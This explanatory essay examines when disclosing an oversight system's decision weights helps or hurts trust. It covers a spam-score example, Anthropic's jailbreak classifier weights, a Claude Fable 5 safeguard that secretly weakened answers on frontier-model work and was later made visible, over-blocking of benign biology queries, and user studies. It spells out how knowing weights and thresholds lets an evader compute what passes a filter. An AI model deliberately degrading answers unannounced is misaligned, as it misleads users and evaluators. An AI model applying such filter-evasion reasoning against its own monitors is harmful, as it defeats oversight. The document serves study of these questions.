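# When disclosing internal decision weights helps or hurts trust in AI oversight systems

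## What an oversight system computes and what can be disclosed about it

An oversight system is a filter, monitor or risk score used to decide whether to allow something, block it or send it for review. It may assess a request to a chatbot, a loan application or an action that an AI system proposes. Banks have used such scores for decades, courts consult them when deciding who waits for trial in jail, and AI companies run filters on people's conversations with their models.

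Most AI oversight systems combine several signals into one number and act when that number reaches a threshold. The aggregation rule consists of the signals, the decision weights (the numbers that set how much each signal counts), the method of combining them, and the threshold. Operators have to choose how much of this rule to reveal, and to whom. Disclosure can help people check a decision and rely on the system for good reasons, but it can also teach people how to evade it. The word "transparency" covers all of these choices, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* finds little consensus on what the word means when applied to algorithms.

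### From signals to a decision

Take an invented messaging service that wants to find accounts that send spam. For each account it computes three signals between 0 and 1: how fast the account sends messages, how new the account is, and how many of its messages are near-copies of one another. One account has a sending-rate signal of 0.6, a newness signal of 0.2 and a copying signal of 0.9. The weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the score is

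0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.61.

The service sends every account that scores 0.6 or more to a human moderator, so this account, at 0.61, goes to review. Suppose it belongs to the secretary of an amateur football club, who has just sent the season's fixtures to eighty members. The flag is then a false positive, a harmless case that the system flags. The secretary is the scored person, whose conduct the system scores. The moderator is the score user, who relies on the score to decide about someone else.

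The result also depends on how the service combines the signals. If it used the highest signal instead of the weighted sum, the secretary's account would score 0.9, and sending more slowly would not lower that score. The change would also send some accounts to review that pass under the weighted sum, such as one with signals of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, whose weighted sum is 0.46. Under the highest-signal rule, the service would have a threshold to publish but no weights.

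High-traffic services often screen in two stages, running a check that takes little computation on everything and a more intensive one on whatever the first check flags. Suppose the messaging service computes the full score only for accounts whose sending-rate signal exceeds 0.65. The secretary's account, at 0.6, now passes, and the service never compares its messages. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the account gets a full score and is sent to review. A published list of three weights would mislead people about this design, because two of the three signals have no effect on the result for any account below the threshold.

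*Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that surveys how large AI companies screen traffic, describes two-stage filters at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google's first check sends about 8% of traffic to a larger model. Together, the two stages perform better than the larger model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

### Decision weights and network parameters

Anthropic has published the decision weights of one such filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, prompts that attackers write to get harmful information past a model's safeguards. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the model's own internal activity, scores every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores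 the exchange too. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier,

where each z is a logit, a raw score that a standard formula converts into a probability. When Anthropic ran the filter alongside live traffic for a month from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the flag rate was 0.05% of queries.

An attacker gains very little from knowing the 0.55 and 0.45 weights. Cunningham and colleagues found that equal weights were close to the best possible in a test of a similar pair of classifiers, so an attacker who guessed equal weights would have been nearly right. The attacker needs to know how a particular wording moves each logit, which depends on the parameters inside the networks. Unlike a decision weight, which applies to a signal a person can name, such as sending rate, a parameter is a number the network learns in training, and usually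 nobody can say what it represents. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, which the paper uses to estimate costs, even a probe across all 46 layers with 4,096 values each would have about 188,000 coefficients, and a small language model has billions of parameters.

Some classifiers have no short list of weights to disclose. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that read a policy in ordinary language and reason about whether a text breaks it. Both are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, but those parameters are not a table of factors and points. The written policy is the closest thing to a readable rule, and it is an imperfect guide to what the classifier will do. In OpenAI's internal test, which gave the models several policies at once, the larger model matched the reference labels on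 every policy for only 46.3% of inputs. The models also write out their reasoning, but OpenAI warns that this text can contain language that does not reflect the policy. An operator who presented it as the reason for a decision might therefore give the wrong reason.

### The steps of disclosure

An operator can disclose nothing, publish everything, or choose one of several levels in between. The least it can disclose about a single decision is notice, which means telling someone that the system acted on their case, with or without giving a reason. The table uses the examples of the football secretary, who has nothing to hide, and a spammer who wants to avoid detection.

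| What the service reveals | What the secretary learns | What the spammer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | A program may judge the account | Little, since most spammers expect a filter |
| Notice of the decision | The account is under review, and she can ask for help | This batch failed, so the next should differ |
| The reason: "many near-copies" | She can explain the fixture list | Vary the wording |
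| The list of factors | She can look for a mistake, such as a wrong opening date | Which three things to work on |
| The weights | Sending rate added most to her score | Where a given change lowers the score most |
| The threshold | She was over by 0.01, a close call worth disputing | How much change is enough |
| The full code or model | An expert can rerun her case and look for bugs | Unlimited tests in private |

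A reason can be true and still leave out the larger cause. Copying is the secretary's highest signal, but it adds less to her score (0.27) than her sending rate does (0.30), and she learns this only when she sees the weights.

The weights and threshold are much more useful together than separately. From the weights alone, the spammer can work out that cutting the sending-rate signal by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.05 and that the same cut in newness lowers it by 0.02, but not whether either cut is enough to pass. Knowing the threshold as well lets the spammer calculate exactly what will pass. An old account has a newness signal of 0 and identical messages have a copying signal of 1, so the account passes if 0.5 × r + 0.3 is less than 0.6, where r is the sending-rate signal. This means any r below 0.6 passes. The secretary can use the same calculation to see that she needed to lower her own sending-rate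 signal by just over 0.02, and spreading the fixtures over another hour might have been enough.

Even when the numbers are withheld, the spammer can learn more about the rule than the secretary can. A spammer with a hundred throwaway accounts can send batches that differ in one respect, see which ones trigger a notice, and estimate the rest of the rule from the pattern. The secretary has only one account and cannot run the same tests. Secrecy still hinders the spammer, because each failed trial uses up an account.

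An operator can also disclose a rule's results without disclosing the rule itself, such as the share of flagged accounts that turn out to be spam, or whether false positives fall more heavily on one group. These figures would support the secretary's complaint without showing the spammer what to change to avoid being flagged.

### Who needs to know, and why

*Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they see. People who are scored mostly want to correct a mistake, contest a decision or find out what to do differently. For these purposes, the secretary needs her own three signals more than the code. The moderator needs to know when to doubt the score, and a record of past errors near the threshold would help with that more than the weights would.

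Auditors test whether the rule does what the operator claims. They need the data and the working system, since a list of weights cannot show how often the score is wrong. Regulators need enough to decide whether the system is lawful and to order changes. The public, including journalists and researchers, has to judge whether anyone should run such a system and whether the regulators are doing their job. But the public also includes the spammer, who can read any web page the secretary can.

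Access also does not guarantee understanding. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. For example, anyone can read the two Anthropic weights, but few people could use them to tell whether the filter treated a particular request correctly.

### More trust and calibrated trust

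Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that people's trust should match what a system can do, and that more trust is not a gain in itself. Operators nonetheless often defend disclosure by saying that it builds trust. Lee and See called trust that matches a system's abilities "calibrated trust". A person who has it relies on a system when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes two failures of calibration, overtrust (blind acceptance) and undertrust (blanket rejection).

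Suppose half of the messaging service's accounts with scores between 0.60 and 0.65 are spam, compared with 95% of those above 0.8. A moderator with calibrated trust would read the secretary's messages before acting and would spend less time on an account at 0.85. If seeing the weights made the moderator more confident about both accounts, trust would rise, but decisions near the threshold would probably get worse.

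*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each one by its content, so simply being given an explanation could make them rely more on the AI. When the model was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

The study by Ventura and colleagues suggests that the content of a disclosure matters. They asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge fifteen AI predictions about skin lesions after reading one of five introductions to the system. One introduction showed that small distortions of a picture, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly change the prediction. Only this disclosure of limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of single cases. Practice over the fifteen cases brought no steady improvement, and the set of cases a person saw explained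 substantially more of the variation than the introduction did. The participants were lay people and saw no decision weights, so the study does not show what effect disclosing the weights would have had.

### Gaming and improvement

People who learn a rule may change their behavior, and some of that change is welcome. Gaming means changing what the system measures without changing what the operator wants to detect. For example, a spammer who rewords every message by machine lowers the copying signal but still sends spam. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) distinguishes gaming, where changing the measured features has no effect on the outcome that the score predicts, from improvement, where people put effort into something that underlies the features and the outcome changes as well.

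*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes someone who learns that credit scores reward prompt payment and modest borrowing, and adopts both habits to get a loan. The motive is strategic, but the person becomes a better borrower. The paper contrasts this with a drug smuggler who learns that last-minute tickets bought with cash attract attention, and so books two weeks ahead by credit card but carries the same drugs.

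The football secretary fits neither description well. If she spreads the fixtures over two evenings, she changes only the measurement, as a gamer would, but the service now classifies her correctly. Cofone and Strandburg call this error correction and count it as a benefit. They also apply the term to job applicants who change their names to avoid a bias that a system learned from earlier hiring. So a change in scores after disclosure does not show whether the rule has become less accurate. To find out, someone has to check what the people whose scores changed went on to do.

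Observers disagree about this in the case of credit scoring. Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, writes in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (June 2026) that once people understood how credit scores worked, an industry grew up to raise scores without making anyone more creditworthy. Talbert may be right, and so may Cofone and Strandburg, because a credit score has many inputs and some are more closely related to repayment than others. Repayment records would help settle the question if they showed whether people who raised their scores after learning the rule repaid as reliably as others with the same score.

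### Three positions

Supporters of publication argue that people judged by a rule can find errors, challenge its assumptions or improve the conduct it scores if they know its factors and weights. Outsiders can also check whether the rule is sensible. Publication also makes it harder for operators, who have their own reasons to hide a poor rule, to make excuses for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game a decision rule only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure, and that officials and companies overstate the danger of gaming when they cite it as a blanket objection to disclosure. They would decide for each system which parts are safe to disclose, rather than require everyone to publish everything.

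The case for secrecy is strongest where opponents study the rule and adapt to it. Bradley Morrison, head of the FBI's tracking technology unit, said in an affidavit that knowledge of the bureau's phone-tracking equipment could lead to countermeasures and "completely disarm" its ability to gather data that way. Other defenders of secrecy point to tax audits and airport screening, where cheats or terrorists would learn from a published rule what to avoid. Even the discussion site Reddit, which had made most of its code public by 2014, kept a small part called "vote fuzzing" secret so that spam programs could not use the published code to wreck its voting system.

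Talbert distinguishes audit transparency from operational transparency, and wants to show the rule to qualified inspectors but not to the people it scores. In The Regulatory Review, he treats public disclosure as risky when three conditions hold together: the scored parties have strong incentives to beat the system, they have the technical skill to work out how inputs affect decisions, and the system measures something other than what the institution cares about. The people scored would still learn that an algorithm was involved and what general categories of information it used, and would have a meaningful way to challenge the result. Regulators, auditors and approved researchers would see the details under controlled access. Talbert accepts that this makes it harder for individuals to contest a decision, and that the arrangement's effectiveness is limited by the regulator's ability to interpret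 what it receives.

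## Claude Fable 5: a hidden safeguard made visible

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the general public. One of the model's safeguards weakened certain answers without notifying the user. Researchers and developers protested, and within about two days the company apologized and announced a replacement that notifies users. Anthropic also explained why it had first kept the safeguard hidden, so readers can compare its argument against notifying users with what happened afterwards.

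### The safeguards at launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of vetted partners because of its abilities in hacking and biology. Fable 5 adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and act when they detect a restricted topic. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that Fable 5 handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic called the handover a "fallback" and told the user whenever it happened. According to the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

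A different safeguard applied to requests for help in building frontier language models, the most advanced of their kind. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, with no fallback and no notice. The safeguard covered work such as pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of a model's training), distributed training infrastructure and machine learning chip design. Anthropic described it on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, copied out the passage before Anthropic revised it.

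Anthropic named three ways of doing this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters, so that a slightly different model answers. With any of these methods, the user would see an ordinary reply from Fable 5. According to a longer extract in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected minimal effects on anything except the development of frontier models.

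Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share would be much larger within those organizations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, which would lower the share.

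Anthropic gave safety as its reason, writing in its *System Card* (2026) that it worries about speeding up other developers, who may build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical safeguard also restrains customers who ignore the terms. A separate classifier, with notices, covered distillation, so the hidden safeguard was not an anti-distillation measure, although both concern competitors.

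### What the critics objected to

The protest began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the central complaint that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and never know. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI". He did not object in the same way to the cybersecurity and biology filters, writing that they could frustrate users but that Anthropic was within its rights to run them and was at least being consistent.

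Notice helps a user tell a deliberately limited answer from an ordinary failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher sends 1,000 questions about training infrastructure and a hidden safeguard limits the answers to 100 of them. If limited answers are poor 60% of the time and ordinary answers 10% of the time, she gets 60 poor answers that were limited and 90 that are poor because the problem was hard or the model made a mistake. Any one of those 150 has a 40% chance of having been limited on purpose. Without notice, she might abandon a good idea because she thinks the best available model could not make it work. With notice, she would know which 60 questions to take elsewhere.

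The doubt also spread to people the safeguard never affected, because they couldn't rule out that it had affected them. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world in his own field, building models. His work was close to the topics on Anthropic's list, so he had good reason to be wary, much more than someone using Fable 5 to plan a holiday.

Hidden limits would also have distorted outside evaluations. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported critics' concern that academics would be unable to benchmark the model, meaning test it on standard tasks used to compare models, or use it for AI research in the public interest. If a safeguard secretly weakened Fable 5 on tasks about training other models, a tester would record a low score and might conclude that the model could do little to speed up AI research.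 Safety researchers who drew that conclusion would be underestimating the underlying model, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Anthropic's own results show how much easier it is to interpret a test when testers can see the interventions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 took over. Since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying model, these fallbacks probably explain most of the gap between their scores. Without the refusal count, a reader could easily have concluded that Fable 5 was a weaker programmer. Anthropic also gives some outside testers versions of its models with and without safety training, but an academic with an ordinary account has only the public version.

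Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so giving notice of it could not answer their objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the leading model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

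### The reversal

Late on Wednesday, June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Requests flagged as frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8, as those flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said in a statement to Wired, and it apologized.

In a longer statement, which Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained why it had first hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, which had allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company now thought that users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why. It also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

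Fortune (2026) described the result as "at least part" of what the critics had asked for. Anthropic had made the restriction visible but kept it in place. Willison welcomed the end of the invisible limits but wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

The form of notice depends on how a person uses the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically and the user sees which model handled the request. When a developer's software calls the model through an API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a refusal category, but the developer can choose to have another model answer instead.

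| What a user could learn | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | Yes, from the system card | Yes |
| Its topics | Three examples | The same three examples |
| Whether it acted on a request | No | Yes |
| The reason | No | Yes, as a category on the API |
| Which model answered | Fable 5, with no sign of any limit | Opus 4.8, by name |
| Share of traffic affected | About 0.03% | No figure in the revised passage |
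| Decision weights and threshold | No | No |

Anthropic now tells users when the safeguard acts on their requests and why, but it has not disclosed the aggregation rule. It published the two weights of its earlier filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no equivalent numbers for Fable 5. In describing the safeguard, the revised system card also replaces the 0.03% estimate with a statement that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research". Users therefore know less than before about how often the safeguard acts on other people's requests.

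### Does visibility cause false positives?

Anthropic's argument is plausible. Notices help a persistent sender map the filter, just as they help the spammer with a hundred accounts. If the filter covers only the most obvious cases, the sender will soon find similar requests that pass. The operator can widen the filter, but it will then catch more harmless requests too. With an invisible safeguard, the sender has to judge from the quality of an answer whether the safeguard was triggered, which is slower and less certain.

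An incident later in June supports one part of this argument, that making a filter more robust can produce more false positives. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the company still trained a stronger classifier. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

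The Amazon researchers would have known their technique had worked even without notices, because the model gave them the vulnerabilities, so it does not follow that visibility was to blame. Hiding a safeguard offers more protection where a weakened answer is hard to recognize, as with advice on designing a large training run. The argument for hiding safeguards is therefore stronger for frontier model development than for hacking, where people can often test an answer by running it.

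Anthropic also had a reason for broad filters that was unrelated to notice. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls this buffer the "safety margin". It made the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers much larger than in any earlier launch. In the system card, Anthropic explains that it prioritized robustness and coverage to release the model sooner, and would improve precision later. Many false positives in the first weeks thus resulted from the decision to release early.

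An update to the biology filter suggests that much of this drawback was temporary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The filter remained visible throughout. With advice from internal and external experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules.

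The 85% figure counts fallbacks rather than errors. An operator can reduce fallbacks simply by raising the threshold, but would then miss more dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or harmful ends), but it doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change. If the classifier still catches dangerous requests as well as it did before, the visible filter became far more precise in about two months. In that case, secrecy would have saved Anthropic time, as its June statement also implies, but would not have been the only way to reduce false positives.

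The claim that the hidden safeguard had very few false positives is harder to assess. The 0.03% estimate measures how much traffic the safeguard would affect, but not how many of those requests would be affected by mistake. Users could not report errors they could not see, so Anthropic would have had to find them itself by reviewing samples of conversations or running its own tests.

Even if the invisible safeguard made fewer mistakes, it would not necessarily have done less harm to the people it wrongly flagged, because a hidden false positive may do more damage than a visible one. A visible fallback gives the user a somewhat worse answer, but the user knows to check it or use another service. If the answer is secretly weakened, the user may build on it. The techniques were also difficult to control. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model,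 which the company investigated as a possible sign of distress, but the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

In Anthropic's defense, the policy was not secret, since the company disclosed on page 13 of the system card that the safeguard existed, which topics it covered and what kinds of technique it used. But users could not tell from this general warning whether a particular answer was weak on purpose. Every reader in the field therefore had a reason to doubt the model's answers and no way to settle that doubt. If Anthropic had said nothing, more people would have trusted the model, but with less justification.

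Publishing the policy also reduced the benefit of hiding each decision, because the organizations Anthropic most wanted to slow down were AI developers, who are among the most likely readers of a system card. A large laboratory that suspects a limit has staff who can look for a pattern across many projects. Anthropic kept some advantage, since the laboratory could not learn from the policy what had happened to any single request. The people least able to detect the limit, such as a graduate student with one project, were often the ones Anthropic had the least reason to worry about.

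### Complaints about the visible filters

Users quickly found mistakes in the filters that notified them. In a June 10 test by Understanding AI, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" caused the system to switch to the weaker model. By the time Understanding AI published its article, the same question received a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

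Observers had little time to see how the newly visible safeguard for frontier model development performed. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the stronger cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more routine coding.

After the return, Anthropic published a detailed account of how its cybersecurity classifiers should treat four categories of use. They should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing software exploits. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging and studying historical vulnerabilities. They should often allow low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but Anthropic acknowledges that it blocks a large fraction of these as part of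 the safety margin. The company said it can adjust the size of the margin but gave no threshold.

This kind of disclosure helps an ordinary user more than a table of weights would. A programmer who sees a fallback while debugging can check the list and find that Anthropic would probably count it as a false positive. An attacker learns little from the list, because it describes what the filter is for, such as blocking ransomware, but not how the filter recognizes a request.

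Biology users had more reason to complain, because Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic acknowledged this in August and said it had expected to frustrate people with legitimate questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. After loosening the safeguards, Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks when people asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

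On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% figure may count the August improvement again. The interventions had been a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

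Visible fallbacks helped users document the over-blocking. They could quote a harmless question, show that it had caused a fallback, and compare cases with one another. Developers could count the interruptions and decide whether to use another company's model. Neither group could have done this if Fable 5 had given slightly worse answers to the same questions without any notice.

It is less clear that the complaints caused the improvement. Anthropic already knew its biology filter was too broad, because it had designed the filter that way, and it had promised at launch to make its classifiers more precise. In its August post, Anthropic credits expert feedback on the new rules and does not identify any error it learned of from a user's report. Complaints and the risk of losing customers may still have affected how quickly the company acted. The protein question comes closest to a direct test.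 The block disappeared soon after a journalist encountered it, but the article does not establish that his query prompted the fix.

Trust recovered only partly, at least among the critics who wrote about it. On June 11 Lambert added a note to his article praising Anthropic for the quick change, which he said addressed one of his main concerns but did not fully address "the trust that has been broken". His remaining doubt is reasonable, because users can see a notice when it appears but cannot confirm that an answer without one came from the model at full strength. They have to rely on Anthropic's word or on someone with access to its internal systems, such as the independent evaluator METR.

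## Experiments that show people the numbers behind a score

Fable 5's users learned when a safeguard acted on their requests, but they never saw its decision weights. Anthropic also changed the policy for everyone at once, so there was no comparable group of users who weren't notified. In experiments, researchers can give randomly chosen people the same advice from the same model, show only some of them the numbers behind it, and compare what the groups do.

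The results depend a good deal on how the researchers measure trust. Some ask people how much they trust the system (reported trust), while others measure how far people's decisions follow its advice (reliance). One can rise without the other, and neither shows whether trust is calibrated unless the researchers also check when the advice was right.

### Apartment prices with the weights visible or hidden

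*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression model, which computes a weighted sum like the messaging service's spam score.

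The simpler version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The longer version kept these weights and added six more, for features such as bedrooms, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model with two or eight features and either visible or hidden weights, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The four groups with a model also saw its rounded prediction for each apartment, which was the same across those groups for all but one apartment.

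Each person practiced on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights had the cause of this mistake on their screens, a weight of $350,000 per bathroom.

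Seeing the two weights made people much better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. Following it more closely would have helped them, because their own adjustments made their estimates less accurate on average than the model's. On apartment 12, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same pattern.

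The paper reports test statistics for these outcomes. They correspond to the following approximate effects in standard deviations, where psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Effect of visible weights | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | Not measured |
| Following it on ordinary apartments | 0.06, not significant | 0.06, not significant | 0.09, not significant |
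| Departing from its price for apartment 12 | 0.19 less | 0.34 less | 0.01, not significant |

The first row compares people who saw two weights with the other three groups that had a model. The second compares the two-weight group with people who had the eight-feature model but saw no weights. The third compares everyone who saw weights with everyone who had a model but saw no weights.

The harm was therefore smaller than the gain in understanding, and it did not appear in every case. Apartment 11, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. Showing people the weights did not significantly change how far they departed from the model's price. The researchers suggest that the apartment may not have been unusual enough.

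People who saw all eight weights were worst at predicting the model's output, departed most from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors. The researchers ran this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered tests, but the result appeared in both of the first two experiments.

People's reported trust did not always match their reliance on the model. In the first experiment, people who saw two weights said they were more confident in the model than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Yet their estimates followed the model no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not statistically significant.

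### Information overload and unusual cases

In the third experiment, the 1,000 participants instead priced all twelve apartments before they learned that a model existed, then revised their estimates with its help. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of reliance. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees the model's estimate of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the model's estimate, for a weight of 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw a two-feature model with its weights and people who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Showing the weights also no longer did harm on unusual apartments.

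Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the change. In the earlier experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's output still on the screen. Those who knew the weights had guessed high, and seeing that guess may have raised their own estimate. The other explanation is information overload. People busy with numbers about the model may have looked less closely at the apartment, whereas those who had already priced it themselves had an earlier chance to notice the extra bathrooms.

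The fourth experiment had 800 participants, used only the two-feature model, and removed the step in which people guessed the model's output. Half the participants saw a message in red above each unusual apartment, which said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. One of the unusual apartments was apartment 12 from the earlier experiments. The other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,140,000.

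Without the message, people who saw the weights again departed less from the inflated prices, by about 0.37 and 0.35 standard deviations, so the harm did not depend on having a high guess on the screen. With the message, the differences fell to 0.00 and 0.16, and neither was significant. For the tiny apartment, the data are consistent with anything from no remaining harm to about as much as before.

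These results are consistent with information overload, but the researchers did not measure where people directed their attention. Another possible explanation is that seeing exactly how a model reached a price may make the price look justified, an effect that a warning could also counter. The warning message improved people's estimates by about a third of a standard deviation. But someone has to know which cases are unusual to provide such a warning, and the researchers knew because they had designed the cases. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. In the messaging service, a note that all eighty recipients belonged to the same club might help the moderator more than the three weights would.

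In this study, the weights hindered lay people working through a series of cases but helped the researchers, who were specialists looking for a fault. The researchers used the coefficients to design the unusual apartments, since the coefficients made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They write that this would have been harder with a hidden model.

### Learning from outcomes

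People who use a score could also learn when to trust the system by seeing how its earlier predictions turned out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared this feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI model's forecast. The model was right about 79% of the time on couples outside its training data.

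Some participants saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model, either overall or for the couple in each case. Some learned after each case what the couple had actually done, and others got both or neither. The model combined many decision trees and had no short list of weights, so the charts showed estimates of each factor's influence.

Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of those four estimates was statistically significant. Neither kind of chart detectably improved accuracy. Feedback reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the second.

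Feedback increased people's reliance on the AI more than their accuracy because it also made their reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's forecast rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it doubled to 6.6%. After following a forecast that proved worse than their own first guess, people often turned against the next one. A moderator who sees hundreds of outcomes might learn better than participants who judged ten scored cases, but these experiments can't show whether that is true. Ventura and colleagues also found no steady improvement over fifteen cases.

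### Explanations that hide the real factors

The bar charts were meant to describe the model accurately, but an operator can also choose an explanation because it looks acceptable. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested this with a model that advised whether to release defendants on bail before trial.

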